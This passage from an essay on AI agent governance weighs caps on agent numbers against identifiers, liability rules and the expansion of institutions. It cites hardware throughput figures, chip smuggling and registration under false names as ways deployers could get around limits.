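Rules specific to agents are mostly voluntary so far. In January 2026 Singapore published a governance framework for agents, which recommends that organisations limit what an agent can do and keep people accountable for its actions. Soon afterwards, the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards, including work on how agents should identify themselves.

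Liability rules are further along. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software as a product, so that people can claim compensation for injury or damage from a defective AI system without proving that its maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover free software developed or supplied outside a business. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

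The nearest precedent for regulating the number of agents comes from finance. Since 2018, the EU's rules for financial markets have required trading firms to mark orders that an algorithm generated and to identify the algorithm. Exchanges must be able to slow the flow of orders, halt trading, and limit how many orders a firm sends for each trade it completes. Identifiers, rate limits and circuit breakers therefore already work together in one industry, but they are easy to enforce there because exchanges know all their members and can expel any who disobey.

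### Private machines, foreign hosts and false names

Open models that people run on their own chips could get around limits on the number of agents, but the problem is reduced because very large numbers need a lot of hardware. In *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), aistack, a benchmarking project of the Belgian research centre imec, ran open models on hardware that a company might own. A machine with eight B200 chips could serve 24 sessions of the model GLM-5.2 at once, or three per chip. The larger Kimi K3 needed a machine with more memory, which could serve only 16 sessions. Kimi K3 solved 86 percent of the coding tasks, which may have been in its training data, but took about eight times as long as Claude Code.

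At three sessions per chip, a million private agents would need about 333,000 chips. These would cost about $17 billion at the price Aguirre gives for B200s, and they would be hard to hide. Private owners could get closer to NVIDIA's 57.5 sessions per chip by tuning their machines or choosing a smaller model. A person can hide one dangerous agent in an office, so open models weaken rules about what agents may do much more than they weaken limits on how many there are.

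Many small owners could still run a large number of agents between them without reporting. A machine with eight chips is far below Aguirre's reporting threshold, and 50,000 such machines would run 1.2 million sessions. Lowering the threshold would require universities and ordinary firms to report too, a drawback Aguirre expects as hardware gets faster.

Agents hosted abroad would be harder to regulate, because even a perfectly enforced American cap would not cover the 28 percent of the world's AI computing power that has gone to other countries since 2022. If that share held for the chips shipped through 2027, about 530 million of the 1.9 billion possible agents would be abroad, and companies could build their next data centres there too. Aguirre proposes an international agreement, with export controls on countries that stay out, but such controls can be evaded. Stewart reports that trade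 data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $50,000 each, that is 60,000 chips. If they were as good as the GB300, they could run about 3.5 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but older chips would run far fewer.

Requiring identifiers works better than capping numbers when agents run abroad, because the country that receives an agent's requests can enforce the requirement. A Belgian bank can refuse an agent that has no valid identifier, whether it runs in Texas or in Malaysia.

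A deployer can get around quotas, equal allowances and any tax with a free allowance per account by registering under many names. Limits on computing power don't have this problem, because a chip does the same work whoever claims to own it. Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, could help protect the other rules. An issuer such as a government would give only one credential to each person, who could prove to a website that they held it without revealing their identity. This would stop one person from posing as many, but a deployer could still pay other people to use their credentials.

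### Expand the institutions instead

All these measures aim to change the number of agents. The alternative is to let the number grow and enlarge the institutions, with agents doing much of their work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that governments should remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI, and should start now to build AI tools for making decisions and agreements. The institutions' capacity would then grow with their workload, and nobody would have to give up trillions of dollars of useful work.

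But MacAskill and Moorhouse also give the best reason to doubt that this would be enough. Faster technology doesn't speed up the people who have to respond to it, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on emergency approval of Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century's changes while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers might help a lot, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

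Legislation is slower still. Aguirre counts about three and a half years from the proposal of the EU's AI Act to its entry into force. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the capacity to run agents would grow about 200-fold in that time. This delay is a problem for caps as well as for expansion, since both need new laws, although a cap already in place would give the other institutions time to catch up.

Limiting the growth of all agents to the pace of the slowest institution would mean giving up a great deal of useful work. Suppose a court system can double its capacity in three years, while the number of agents would otherwise grow about 97-fold. A general cap that held agents to the court's rate of growth would rule out 98 percent of the possible agents, most of which would never have used a court. Limiting what agents may file would protect the court while giving up only a small fraction of that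 work. No similar limit would protect wages, because an agent that competes with a bookkeeper doesn't have to apply to any office first. To protect bookkeepers, a government would have to limit or tax the agents' work itself, or let pay fall and compensate the people who lose.
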